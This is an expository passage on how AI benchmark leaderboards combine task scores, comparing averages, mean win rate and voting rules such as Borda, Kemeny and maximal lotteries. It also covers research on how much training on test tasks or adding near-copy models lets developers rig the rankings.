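Adding a model doesn't change any other model's average score, so it can't reorder the other models in a ranking by averages. Averages are instead sensitive to noisy labels. Zhang and Hardt imagine replacing some of a task's answer labels at random, so that every model scores at chance on the affected questions. The expected ranking on the task stays the same, but the gaps between models shrink, so the task has less influence on the average.

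In the invented table of three models earlier, A's lead over B in mathematics, 90 to 60, gave it the higher average. Suppose the mathematics test is multiple choice with four options, and 90% of its labels become random. The expected scores are then 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 25 = 31.5 for A and 28.5 for B. A's lead on the test shrinks from 30 points to three, and B now has the higher average, 55.5 against 54.5. B overtakes A on average once more than 80% of the labels are random.

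This much noise is unrealistic. If a real test's answer key has random errors in a few per cent of its questions, the gaps between models' scores shrink by only a few per cent. The example mainly shows that an average gives more weight to tasks with more widely spread scores, whether or not anyone chose those weights.

Mean win rate has the opposite problem, because it gives every task the same weight however noisy it is. If a task's labels were all random, the models' scores on it would differ only by luck. On a long test those differences would be small and would hardly affect an average score, but mean win rate would give the resulting ranking as much weight as any other task's.

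### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt set out to measure how easily such irrelevant changes reorder real benchmarks, and whether that is related to how much the tasks disagree. They measure disagreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard statistic for agreement between rankings, subtracted from one:

Diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

Here n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all tasks and the mean of those totals. Diversity ranges from 0, when every task ranks the models identically, to 1, when all the rank totals are equal. In the nine-task example, before L4 is added, the totals are 17, 17 and 20, with a mean of 18. S is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and diversity is 1 − 72/1944, or about 0.96.

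Sensitivity is the greatest distance between the original ranking and any ranking that the irrelevant changes can produce. Zhang and Hardt measure that distance in two ways:

τ = (number of pairs that change order) / (m(m − 1)/2)

MRC = (largest change in any model's rank) / (m − 1)

MRC stands for maximum rank change. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The definition of an irrelevant change depends on how the benchmark combines its tasks.

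For benchmarks that average scores, the change is label noise. If a share α_j of the labels on task j stays intact, and random labels give a score of p_j, model i is ranked by the sum over all tasks of

α_j × s_ij + (1 − α_j) × p_j,

where s_ij is its original score. The second term is the same for every model, so only α_j × s_ij affects the order. Sensitivity is therefore the most that anyone could reorder the models by choosing new weights for the tasks. Zhang and Hardt let these weights fall as low as 1%, and lower still where some tasks had much more widely spread scores than others. They calculated the effect instead of relabelling any questions. In a real test with 99% random labels, chance would also scramble the order of the models.

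For benchmarks that use mean win rate, Zhang and Hardt first ranked only the top fifth of the models. They then searched for the group of lower-ranked models that, when added, most changed the order of the top fifth.

The first test covered seven benchmarks that rank models by average score, and the second covered eleven that rank them by mean win rate. Three of the first seven show the range of results.

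| Benchmark | Models | Diversity | Sensitivity (τ) | Sensitivity (MRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 100 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE mostly contain similar language-understanding tasks, while OpenLLM combines mathematics, science questions and common-sense reasoning. The two measures of sensitivity can give very different results. On GLUE, the worst reweighting reversed only 11% of pairs but moved one model about 62 places. OpenLLM remained unstable even under milder changes that had to leave at least half of every task's labels intact. τ was still 0.13, and one model could move about 45 places.

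The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Among those that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 using τ and 0.77 using MRC. For those that use mean win rate, it was 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt suggest that the weaker correlations may reflect missing scores, which they had to estimate when calculating diversity.

More than half of the mean-win-rate benchmarks had an MRC of at least 0.5. But seven of the eleven compare only 26 image-generating models, so their top fifth is five models, and an MRC of 0.5 means only that one of those five moved two places. Larger leaderboards may be less stable, because there are more models to add. When Zhang and Hardt ranked ten models on random scores and could add any of 990 others, sensitivity was well above the general trend.

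Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. If every task ranks the models identically, no set of positive weights and no added model can change their order, so zero diversity guarantees zero sensitivity. Zhang and Hardt's fitted line also includes two artificial benchmarks, one that repeats a single task and one with random scores, which help determine where its two ends lie. If the correlations also include these benchmarks, they are weaker evidence of how real benchmarks differ from one another.

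Diverse tasks can still be useful despite this trade-off, because a benchmark made of one test copied 57 times would be perfectly stable but measure only one thing. When tasks disagree, the overall order depends on how much weight each task should get, and high sensitivity is a sign that the choice of weights should be justified.

### Averages on newer HELM leaderboards

More recent HELM leaderboards, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, report mean scores. *HELM Arabic* (2025) averages scores on seven tests, and the HELM Long Context leaderboard (September 2025) averages scores on five tasks that require reading very long texts. Neither announcement gives a reason for choosing the mean.

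The published Long Context scores show how much the choice matters. The table lists the five models with the highest means and their mean win rates, calculated from the same scores for all 11 models, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
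| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and mean win rate, but the model ranked second by one measure is fifth by the other. GPT-4.1 mini has a high mean score because it is strong on two question-answering tasks with widely spread scores. Scores on one of these tasks range from 0.56 to 0.88, while scores on the summarising task range only from 0.110 to 0.176, so summarising affects the mean much less. Mean win rate gives each task equal weight, so Llama 4 Maverick's summarising score of 0.161 counts as a full win over GPT-4.1 mini's 0.160.

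The evidence for either order of these four models is weak, because each task had only 100 examples and the four mean scores are within about 0.01 of each other.

The same scores also show that mean win rate violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Amazon Nova Premier and Llama 4 Scout tie on mean win rate. Removing Gemini 2.0 Flash puts Scout ahead, while removing Amazon Nova Lite instead puts Premier ahead. Their mean scores stay at 0.500 and 0.469 in both cases.

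According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project went into maintenance mode in June 2026, so its method may not change again.

### Should a third model count?

IIA matters to buyers because someone choosing between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 learns nothing about either from the fact that HELM also tested Llama-2, so it is odd for Llama-2's inclusion to change the recommendation. Violating IIA also gives power to whoever chooses which models to compare. In the nine-task example, a curator can favour L2 just by including L4, without changing any scores or breaking a rule.

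The case against IIA is that rankings omit the size of the gaps between models, which the positions of other models can help to estimate. On three of the nine tasks, L3 and L4 both lie between L2 and L1. If the four models are a fair sample of those available, L2's lead on these tasks is probably large, while L1's one-place leads on the other six may be small. A rule that satisfies IIA and uses only rankings has to ignore this evidence. But if L4 is just L2 with a few answers spoiled, its position is not evidence of the gap's size. Whether another model is informative therefore depends on how it came to be in the comparison, which the rankings don't show.

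Other models can also show how hard a question is. In June 2025 Stanford CRFM added a method to HELM based on the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and sets

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability)).

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with a question in place of one of the competitors. The group estimated the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions from the answers of 183 models. On held-out answers, the method gave a correct answer a higher predicted probability than a wrong one about 83% of the time.

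When every model answers the same questions, accounting for question difficulty doesn't change the order, because estimated ability and average score rank the models identically. It becomes necessary when models answer different questions, as in HELM's adaptive testing, which saves money by choosing questions to suit each model's estimated ability. A strong model then gets harder questions than a weak one, so their raw percentages aren't comparable and have to be adjusted using difficulties learned from other models.

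Stanford CRFM published the difficulties in advance, so each new model is scored against fixed numbers and doesn't change other models' results. A leaderboard could do the same for mean win rate by choosing a reference panel of models once and reporting every model's win rate against that panel. The panel would still influence the ranking, and its members would need to come from different families, but nobody could move up by entering copies later. Scores in comparable units don't need a panel, though that condition is hard to meet.

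Whoever chooses the tests can still influence the ranking under any of these methods. Stanford CRFM built HELM Arabic with the company Arabic.AI, whose model LLM-X came first. Because the leaderboard averages scores, the choice of tests could have affected that result, but the choice of rival models could not. LLM-X scored highest on six of the seven tests, though, so reweighting them would be unlikely to displace it.

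Developers comparing their own models should be especially careful with mean win rate and average rank, because their candidates, like the merged checkpoints of Soofi S, are often near-copies of one another. A simple check is to remove each candidate in turn and recompute the ranking. If the winner changes, the developer should compare the leading candidates' scores directly.

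## Replacing averages with votes on GLUE and other benchmarks

GLUE and SuperGLUE rank models by their average score on a set of language-understanding tasks. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) re-ranked both leaderboards, along with the multilingual benchmark XTREME, by treating each task's ranking of the models as a vote. They wanted the Kemeny ranking, the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the task rankings, but computing it for GLUE's 105 entries is impractical. The rankings they published use the Borda count as an approximation.

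On GLUE, the first four entries kept their places under the vote. The fifth and sixth, with averages of 87.7 and 87.6, swapped. DIRL moved the most in the new top ten, rising from 11th to 8th and passing an entry whose average was 0.9 points higher. On XTREME, Polyglot fell from third to sixth, behind a model whose average was 1.2 points lower. The vote and the average ordered roughly 4% of pairs differently on GLUE and 9% on XTREME.

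The choice of rule mattered far more when the votes came from individual test examples. On nine datasets for tasks such as summarising and translation, Colombo and colleagues compared the average with two versions of the Borda count. One version pooled the votes from every example and metric, while the other produced a ranking for each metric and then combined the rankings. The three methods produced three different winners on eight of the nine datasets.

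### The human baseline under different rules

Rofin and colleagues tried eight voting rules, five of which give a full ranking, on 30 GLUE entries and 22 SuperGLUE entries. The human baseline, which records how well people do on the same tasks, had the most striking changes in rank.

| Rule | What it counts | Humans on GLUE | Humans on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean score | 15th | 4th |
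| Borda | Rivals outranked on each task | Below 7th | 4th |
| Plurality | First places | 2nd | 1st |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | 2nd | 1st |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten by majority, minus rivals lost to | Tied 4th | 1st |
| Minimax | Size of the worst defeat | Tied 5th | Tied 1st |

On SuperGLUE, people's average score was less than a point below that of the leading model, ERNIE. By pairwise majority, people beat 20 of the 21 models and tied with ERNIE. Their second place on GLUE under plurality is less impressive, because they had the equivalent of only two first places. The models are long out of date, but Rofin and colleagues argued that claims about machines overtaking people on these benchmarks depended on averaging.

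The other three rules only pick a winner. Threshold chooses the entry that comes last on the fewest tasks, Baldwin repeatedly drops the entry with the lowest Borda count and recounts, and the Condorcet rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.

VALUE is a benchmark of 11 video-and-language tasks, but human scores are available for only six. Copeland, Minimax and the Condorcet rule can still rank humans against models, because they compare each pair of entries on the tasks where both have scores. Humans beat all six models and won under all three rules. Comparing entries this way is useful for incomplete leaderboards, but developers can gain by leaving out their worst results, as they can with HELM's mean win rate.

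Whoever sets the task weights can also influence which entry wins. Rofin and colleagues tested whether each of the 22 SuperGLUE entries would be undefeated by weighted majority under some set of weights, and 10 were. T5, for example, is undefeated if two tasks each get half the weight. Any entry that comes first on even one task passes this test, because that task could get all the weight. The test is more informative if the evaluator first sets a minimum weight for each task.

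Near-duplicate metrics have a similar effect. When Rofin and colleagues compared seven small models on accuracy, efficiency and fairness, the plain Borda count favoured two efficient models, partly because each task had four measures of efficiency. Their two-step procedure addresses this by first combining each group of metrics into one ranking, then combining those rankings by vote. With extra weight on accuracy, this procedure ranked a different model, ALBERT, first.

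### Missing and corrupted tasks

Colombo and colleagues tested how much each ranking depends on the choice of tasks. They drew 100 random subsets of tasks at each size, ranked the models on every subset, and compared the results with the ranking that the same rule gave on all the tasks. The Borda rankings stayed closer to their all-task ranking than the rankings by average did. This favours Borda, but stability alone is weak evidence, because a rule that ignored the scores would be perfectly stable.

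Rofin and colleagues instead deleted up to 20% of individual scores at random and looked at how the top seven places changed. Copeland was the most stable rule on GLUE and SuperGLUE, but on VALUE it was no more stable than averaging the scores, and Minimax was the least stable. They did not test the other voting rules or remove whole tasks.

In a simulation with 20 models and 20 tasks, Colombo and colleagues replaced some tasks with ones that ranked the models in reverse. Two to five reversed tasks were enough to make the average put three-quarters of the model pairs in the wrong order, while the two-stage Borda count withstood about ten. The test put the average at a disadvantage because the reversed tasks also had more widely spread scores. If neighbouring models were 0.1 apart on the genuine tasks, they were 1 apart on the reversed ones, so two reversed tasks outweighed 18 genuine ones.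 Rescaling the scores would have removed much of this disadvantage.

Adding a model to a benchmark can change how a voting rule ranks the models already there, which can't happen with an average. Rofin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They started with two GLUE entries, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the first two. The order changed about eight times per run with the Borda count, nine with Dowdall, and three with Copeland or Minimax.

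### The Kemeny ranking in full

John Kemeny proposed his rule in 1959. Let N(X, Y) be the number of metrics that rank model X above model Y. The agreement of an overall ranking R with the metrics is

agreement(R) = the sum of N(X, Y) over all pairs with X above Y in R.

The Kemeny ranking has the highest agreement with the metrics. Without ties, each metric either agrees or disagrees with a given ranking about each pair of models, so the Kemeny ranking also has the fewest disagreements.

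In the nine-task profile that Zhang and Hardt used to argue against mean win rate, six tasks rank L1 above L2, seven rank L2 above L3 and four rank L1 above L3. The order L1, L2, L3 therefore agrees with 6 + 7 + 4 = 17 of the 27 pairwise votes. L2, L3, L1 agrees with 15, and the other four orders agree with between 10 and 14. L1, L2, L3 is the Kemeny ranking because it agrees with the most votes. It goes against only the narrowest majority in the profile's cycle, the 5 to 4 majority for L3 over L1.

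This ranking violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If L2 drops out, L3 beats L1 by five to four, so the order of L1 and L3 reverses.

The rule does satisfy a weaker condition, often called local IIA. Removing the top or bottom model doesn't change the order of the others, apart from ties. Suppose we remove the top model and find an order of the rest with higher agreement than their current one. Putting the top model back in first place would add the same amount of agreement to either order, because it is above all the others in both. The new full ranking would then have higher agreement than the original, which is impossible because the original had the highest. The same argument works for the bottom model, and repeating it shows that any block of neighbours in the ranking keeps its order when the other models are removed, again apart from ties.

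A new model can therefore reorder the others only if it is ranked between some of them, and even then it may not. For example, adding L4, which put L2 ahead of L1 on mean win rate, gives the Kemeny ranking L1, L2, L4, L3. Adding near-copies of a model can still change the order. Suppose three slightly worse copies of L3 join the original three models. Ranking L1 first now overrules four majorities of five to four, one for each version of L3, with margins that total four votes. Ranking L1 last overrules only its six-to-three win over L2, a margin of three votes, so L2 moves into first place.

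H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that meets three requirements. It treats all models alike. If one model beats another by majority, the rule never ranks the winner directly below the loser, so a Condorcet winner always comes first. The rule is also consistent, meaning that if two separate sets of metrics give the same overall ranking, the combined set gives that ranking too.

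Computing the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Ten models have about 3.6 million possible orders, and GLUE's 105 entries have about 10^168. A developer with a handful of checkpoints can try every order. If pairwise majority gives a ranking without cycles, no search is needed, because that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and is therefore the Kemeny ranking.

The Borda count is much faster, and its ranking is guaranteed to have at most five times the minimum number of disagreements. This guarantee is weak, however. On the nine-task profile, the minimum is 10 disagreements out of a possible 27, so the limit of 50 excludes no ranking.

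### Noisy votes on one true order

Young also gave a statistical argument for the Kemeny ranking, based on a model of voting that the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in 1785. Suppose the models have a true order, and each metric ranks any given pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, with independent errors. On the nine-task profile, the probability of the observed votes under a true order that agrees with a of them is proportional to

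p^a × (1 − p)^(27 − a).

Since p is greater than 1 − p, this is highest when a is highest. The Kemeny ranking is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate, the order that, if true, would make the observed votes most probable.

The most likely order may still have less than a 50% chance of being correct. If p is 0.6 and all six orders were equally likely beforehand, the order L1, L2, L3 has a probability of about 47%, and L2, L3, L1 has about 21%. L1 has about a 53% chance of being the best model.

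The argument also depends on the metrics measuring the same thing. A mathematics test and a safety test may rank two models differently and both be correct. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) makes this point about users, whose tastes may differ so much that no single scale of quality explains their votes. It is also doubtful that the metrics are independent, because four versions of accuracy share most of their errors, but the rule counts them as four independent votes.

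Voting is a better fit when a panel of judges assesses the same answers. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six OpenAI and Anthropic models ranked one another's anonymised answers. The paper compares the combined rankings with people's overall preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between models' answers. On one general set of questions, the Kemeny ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, against 0.30 for the Borda count and 0.31 for the best single judge. On another measure of correlation, Kemeny scored 0.36 and Borda 0.35, and a third rule scored slightly higher than both. These gaps are small compared with the variation between questions, which had a standard deviation of 0.54 on the first measure.

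### Maximal lotteries

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task or game as a voter, an approach called Voting-as-Evaluation. The evaluator chooses a voting rule for the properties it guarantees. The paper compares nine rules and recommends maximal lotteries, which assign each model a probability instead of forcing a ranking on models that beat one another in a cycle.

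For each pair of models, the rule takes the margin, which is the number of metrics on which the first does better minus the number on which the second does. It then assigns each model a probability, so that a model drawn with these probabilities has an average margin of at least zero against any rival. Such probabilities always exist, and a computer can find them quickly. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1.

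On the nine-task profile, the probabilities are 5/9 for L1, 1/9 for L2 and 3/9 for L3. Against L1, for example, L2 has a margin of −3 and L3 a margin of +1, so the average is (1/9 × −3) + (3/9 × 1) = 0. The averages against L2 and L3 are also zero. Adding L4 would leave these probabilities unchanged, and L4 would get zero. The same is true of adding the three copies of L3 that upset the Kemeny ranking.

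Lanctot and colleagues list independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) among the rule's properties, but here IIA applies to comparisons between lotteries. The probabilities the rule gives two models can still depend on a third. If L2 drops out, for example, L3 beats L1 and L3's probability rises from 3/9 to 1.

Few developers would want to choose which model to release by a random draw, so the probabilities are more useful as a sign that the metrics do not settle the choice. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues repeat the procedure. In each round, they remove the models with a positive probability and rank them above those that remain.

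All nine voting rules ranked Rainbow first among eight game-playing programs tested on 54 Atari games. The rules differed only in where they placed A3C. It came second under plurality because it had 12 first places, but third, fourth or fifth under the other rules.

The same results show a weakness in the repeated version. A3C and another program, Dueling DQN, tied head to head, so any division of the probability between them is a maximal lottery. The computed division gave A3C a probability of 0.98, but this fell to 0.17 when the researchers added a human player and a random player. The order of the two programs reversed although their scores had not changed. It would be better to report such pairs as tied.

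### Soft Condorcet Optimization

The exact Kemeny ranking is out of reach for very large groups, and many leaderboards lack results for most pairs. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, address both problems by giving each model a numerical rating and adjusting the ratings step by step. For every vote that places model A above model B, the method adds a penalty of

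1 / (1 + exp((θ_A − θ_B) / τ)),

where θ_A and θ_B are the ratings and τ controls how sharply the penalty changes. If A's rating is far above B's, the penalty is close to zero. If it is far below, the penalty is close to one. The total is then close to the number of disagreements that the Kemeny ranking minimises. Because the penalty changes smoothly, gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can reduce it.

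The penalty is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the opposite result. Fitting Bradley–Terry instead minimises the sum of −log P, where P is the probability given to the actual result. Because −log P has no upper limit, one badly mispredicted vote can add a great deal to the sum. This difference can change which model comes first. Suppose two metrics rank three models in the order A, B, C, and three other metrics rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the new method puts it first. Bradley–Terry puts A first, because A wins seven pairwise votes in total and C wins six.

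Lanctot and colleagues prove that the ratings with the lowest total penalty always give a Condorcet winner the maximum rating. Gradient descent may not find those ratings, because it can stop at ratings that no small change improves. They tested gradient descent on 12,680 profiles from PrefLib, a public collection of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. When there was a Condorcet winner, the method put it first at least 92% of the time in every size group up to 500 candidates, but only 56% of the time in profiles with more than 500.

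For the 865 profiles with ten candidates or fewer, they could also compute the exact Kemeny ranking. The approximate and exact rankings disagreed on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the number of candidates. The disagreement was greatest with six candidates, where it averaged less than one of the 15 pairs. But profiles this small don't need an approximation, and the test doesn't show how close the method comes on larger ones.

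The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 human players. The researchers fitted the ratings to most of the games and predicted the finishing order in the other 3,000, repeating this for 50 random splits. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so guessing would put 10.5 pairs in the wrong order on average. Elo ratings and the Copeland rule each got 8.34 pairs wrong, and the new method got 8.10 wrong. A variant that is easier to optimise, but may not rank a Condorcet winner first, got 8.05 wrong.

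The method predicted about 61% of pairs correctly and Elo about 60%. This lead is probably overstated, because the figures come from the point in the fitting when errors on the test games were lowest, and the errors rose afterwards. The evidence for the method is stronger when data are sparse. In simulated tournaments, the method and its variant came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs of players had never met.

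### Small gains against a large loss

All these rules discard the size of the differences between scores. An invented choice between two checkpoints shows what can go wrong.

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Coding | Refusing dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| New | 80.2 | 70.2 | 75.0 |

The new checkpoint wins the vote by two metrics to one, although it gains a fifth of a point on two tests and loses 20 points on the third. The old checkpoint has the higher average, 81.7 to 75.1. Switching to the Borda count, Copeland, the Kemeny ranking or maximal lotteries would not change the winner, because they all follow the majority when there are only two candidates.

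Noise makes this problem with voting worse. If the two checkpoints were equally good at mathematics and coding, the new one would still win both tests, and therefore the vote, by luck about one time in four. If gaps within the margin of error counted as ties, only the safety test would decide the vote, and the old checkpoint would win. That remedy fails if the small gains are real, which they could be on a large enough test.

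Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may ignore useful information in the scores. They also use Nash averaging to show what can go wrong when a method relies on scores whose scales are not comparable. Nash averaging treats evaluation as a contest in which one player picks models and an opponent picks the tasks that suit them least. On the raw Atari scores, the opponent would put all the weight on a skiing game, where every program scored below −10,000. After the researchers rescaled each game from 0 to 1, the method used only four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie for first place. When they added the human and random players, the method replaced three of those four games with others.

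Votes are therefore most useful when the scores have no common unit and no single failure would rule a model out. The two checkpoints meet neither condition, because all three scores are percentages and a 20-point fall on the test of refusing dangerous requests could disqualify the new checkpoint. A minimum score of 90 on that test would exclude it before any vote.

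## How many tasks a developer must train on to top a leaderboard

A minimum score keeps out a bad model only if the score accurately reflects the model's quality. Developers have reason to influence the scores, and selection rules differ in how much influence it takes to change the winner.

Research on rigged elections began with voters who misreport their preferences. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh describe three voters choosing among A, B and C. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. One voter puts A first, another puts B first, and the third prefers C to B and B to A. If the third votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie and A, her last choice, wins. If she puts B first instead, B wins.

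Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved that such opportunities are almost unavoidable. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick exactly one winner from three or more candidates, without using chance, for every possible profile. Any such rule has at least one of these defects:

- One voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.
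- Some candidate cannot win under any profile.
- In some profile, a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

The theorem applies directly to people who vote on a public leaderboard and want a particular company to win. It applies only indirectly to metrics, because a mathematics test has no preferences to misreport. The person who manipulates an automated test is the developer, who is not a voter.

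For this reason, a well-known way around the theorem doesn't help much here. If profiles are single-peaked and the rule picks the median of the voters' favourites, no voter gains by lying. Suppose models A, B and C lie on a line in that order and each ranks first on one metric, so B wins. If C's developer trains on the test that B led until C ranks first on it, C leads on two of the three metrics and becomes the median. A voter whose favourite was B would have had no reason to switch to C.

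Developers can influence a ranking in three ways. They can train on a test, which changes how that metric ranks their model. Voting theorists call this bribery, and *Control and Bribery in Voting* (Faliszewski and Rothe, 2016) describes it as paying voters to change their votes while the voters and candidates stay the same. Developers can also influence which metrics count or which models take part. These correspond to control by adding or deleting voters and candidates, respectively. Whoever runs the election normally has this control, and a developer who publishes its own comparison table is in that position.

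Outsiders can also influence the rankings on a leaderboard that accepts submissions. For rankings based on people's preferences between models' answers, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested the effect of adding ten copies of whichever model most helped a chosen target. The target usually rose between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th.

### Training on the test as bribery

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues study rigging by bribery. They start with a fixed table of models' scores on a set of tasks. A developer trains its model on the test questions from tasks it chooses, which raises the model's scores on those tasks and leaves every other score in the table unchanged. Each task has a cost, and the problem is to decide whether the developer can reach first place within a given budget.

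If a leaderboard uses an ordinal rule under which moving up on a task never hurts a model, the developer may as well push the target model to the top of every task it trains on. The problem is then identical to what voting theorists call shift bribery with all-or-nothing prices. In shift bribery, an outsider pays voters to move one candidate up their rankings without changing the order of the others. With all-or-nothing prices, each voter charges a fixed fee however far the candidate moves.

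Gordienko and colleagues use this match to prove that the problem is NP-hard under the Borda count, and therefore under mean win rate when there are no ties. It remains hard even if training on each task requires the same resources. Training on a task helps more against some rivals than others, so the developer has to find a small set of tasks that closes the gap with every rival.

NP-hardness gives little protection, because the score tables that make the problem slow to solve may never occur in practice. Conitzer and Walsh make this point about the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Finding a successful dishonest vote is NP-hard under that rule, yet experiments often found one quickly, even with hundreds of candidates.

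Benchmarks are also small for problems of this kind. When all tasks cost the same, one fast method for the Borda count selects at most one and a half times the minimum number of tasks, plus one. Standard optimisation software can find the exact minimum for real benchmarks, and all of Gordienko and colleagues' calculations, for thousands of target models, took about two hours on a laptop. In any case, a developer only needs to find a set of tasks it can afford, even if a cheaper set exists.

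### Counting the tasks

A more useful measure is the minimum number of tasks the developer would have to train on to top the leaderboard for the benchmark at hand, which Gordienko and colleagues call the instance-level robustness of the rule. It depends on the scores and on which model is the target, and a tie for first place counts as topping the leaderboard. An invented example with four models and five tasks shows how to calculate it. The target is model D, which comes last on every task.

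| Model | Maths | Coding | History | Logic | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 78 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 76 | 74 | 72 | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| C | 74 | 72 | 70 | 68 | 66 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 68 | 66 | 36 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose that training on a task raises D's score on it to 100. The possible gains are then 30, 32, 34, 64 and 40 points. D's average is 20 points below A's, so over five tasks D has to gain 5 × 20 = 100 points. The quickest way is to take the largest gains first. Logic gives 64 points and translation another 40, which makes 104, so two tasks are enough. In general, if G₁ is the largest possible gain, G₂ the next largest and so on, the robustness of the average is the smallest k for which

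G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ m × Δ,

where m is the number of tasks and Δ is the target's deficit in average score.

Under pairwise majority, D's developer must train on three tasks, because D has to beat A on three of the five. If models are ranked by median score, the developer must also train on three, because A's median is 80 and D needs three scores at least that high.

Under mean win rate, D must train on four tasks to top the leaderboard. A starts with 15 wins and D with none. Each task D trains on gives it three wins and takes one from A. A leads 12 wins to 9 after three tasks, and D leads 12 to 11 after four.

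Mean win rate is hard to rig this way because training on a task can put the target model only one place above that task's previous leader, while on every other task it may still be many places below that rival. Suppose there are m tasks and n models, and the target is last on every task while one rival is first on every task. The target then trails by m(n − 1) wins, and training on a task closes the gap by n wins. With 57 tasks and 22 models, the developer must train on 55 tasks. Under pairwise majority, training on half the tasks is always enough, because the target then comes first on half of them.

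### Results on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard

Gordienko and colleagues treated each model in turn as the target on two benchmarks. For MMLU, they used HELM's scores for 22 models on 57 subjects. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, they used scores from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard for 4,507 models on 24 tasks. The table gives the number of tasks the median target had to train on, first for all models and then for the quarter with the highest average scores.

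| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median score | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

Mean win rate required the most tasks in every column. For pairwise majority, 29 and 12 are the highest values possible, so the typical target had to train on half the benchmark. The small differences between the other three rules on BIG-Bench Hard mean little. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 tasks, so training on 12 guarantees only a tie under pairwise majority, and beating every rival could take 13.

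The figures for the top quarter matter more than those for all models, because a developer is more likely to cheat with a model that is already competitive. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the current leader, could rank first by average score by training on five or fewer subjects. Under mean win rate and pairwise majority, only the model already in first place could.

Among the closest contenders on BIG-Bench Hard, however, 44 models could reach the top by training on five tasks or fewer under the average, compared with 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. The difference between 22 and 15 is within the margin of error, but it gives no reason to prefer mean win rate over pairwise majority for these models.

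The average is weak partly because the targets have a lot of room to improve on a few tasks. To adjust for this, Gordienko and colleagues divided the number of tasks needed by the number needed if every task offered the target's average gain. In the invented example, D's average gain is 40 points, so it would need three such tasks instead of two, a ratio of 0.67. The median ratio for the average was 0.57 on MMLU and 0.81 on BIG-Bench Hard. With a similar adjustment, mean win rate had ratios of 0.90 and 0.92, so its lead on BIG-Bench Hard shrank a lot.

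### If training gives smaller gains

These results assume that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that training on leaked questions may raise a task's score only partly and may lower scores on other tasks. They see the assumption as generous to the developer, but it is more generous under some rules than others. Every extra point raises an average, but under an ordinal rule extra points on a task don't help once the target model ranks first on it.

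Suppose that training lifted D to just one point above A on each chosen task. The gains would be 13, 11, 10, 50 and 21 points, a total of 105, so D would have to train on all five tasks to make up its 100-point deficit. It would still need to train on only four tasks to win under mean win rate and three under pairwise majority, so the average would be the hardest of the three rules to rig. The published comparison therefore applies best to a developer whose model memorises the answers, and may not hold for one whose model gains a few points by practising on similar questions.

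The number of tasks is also an imperfect measure of effort. Gordienko and colleagues argue that training on more tasks takes more effort and is easier to detect. But MMLU's 57 subjects come in one public dataset, so a developer who has the questions for one subject has them for all. A developer who is willing to train on the whole benchmark can win under any of these rules. Mean win rate gives more protection when different organisations keep the tests or when some tests are private.

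### Hard to bribe, easy to pack

Mean win rate is the rule that best resists training on the test, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so adding models to the leaderboard can change how the existing ones rank. A developer can combine this manipulation with training on the test.

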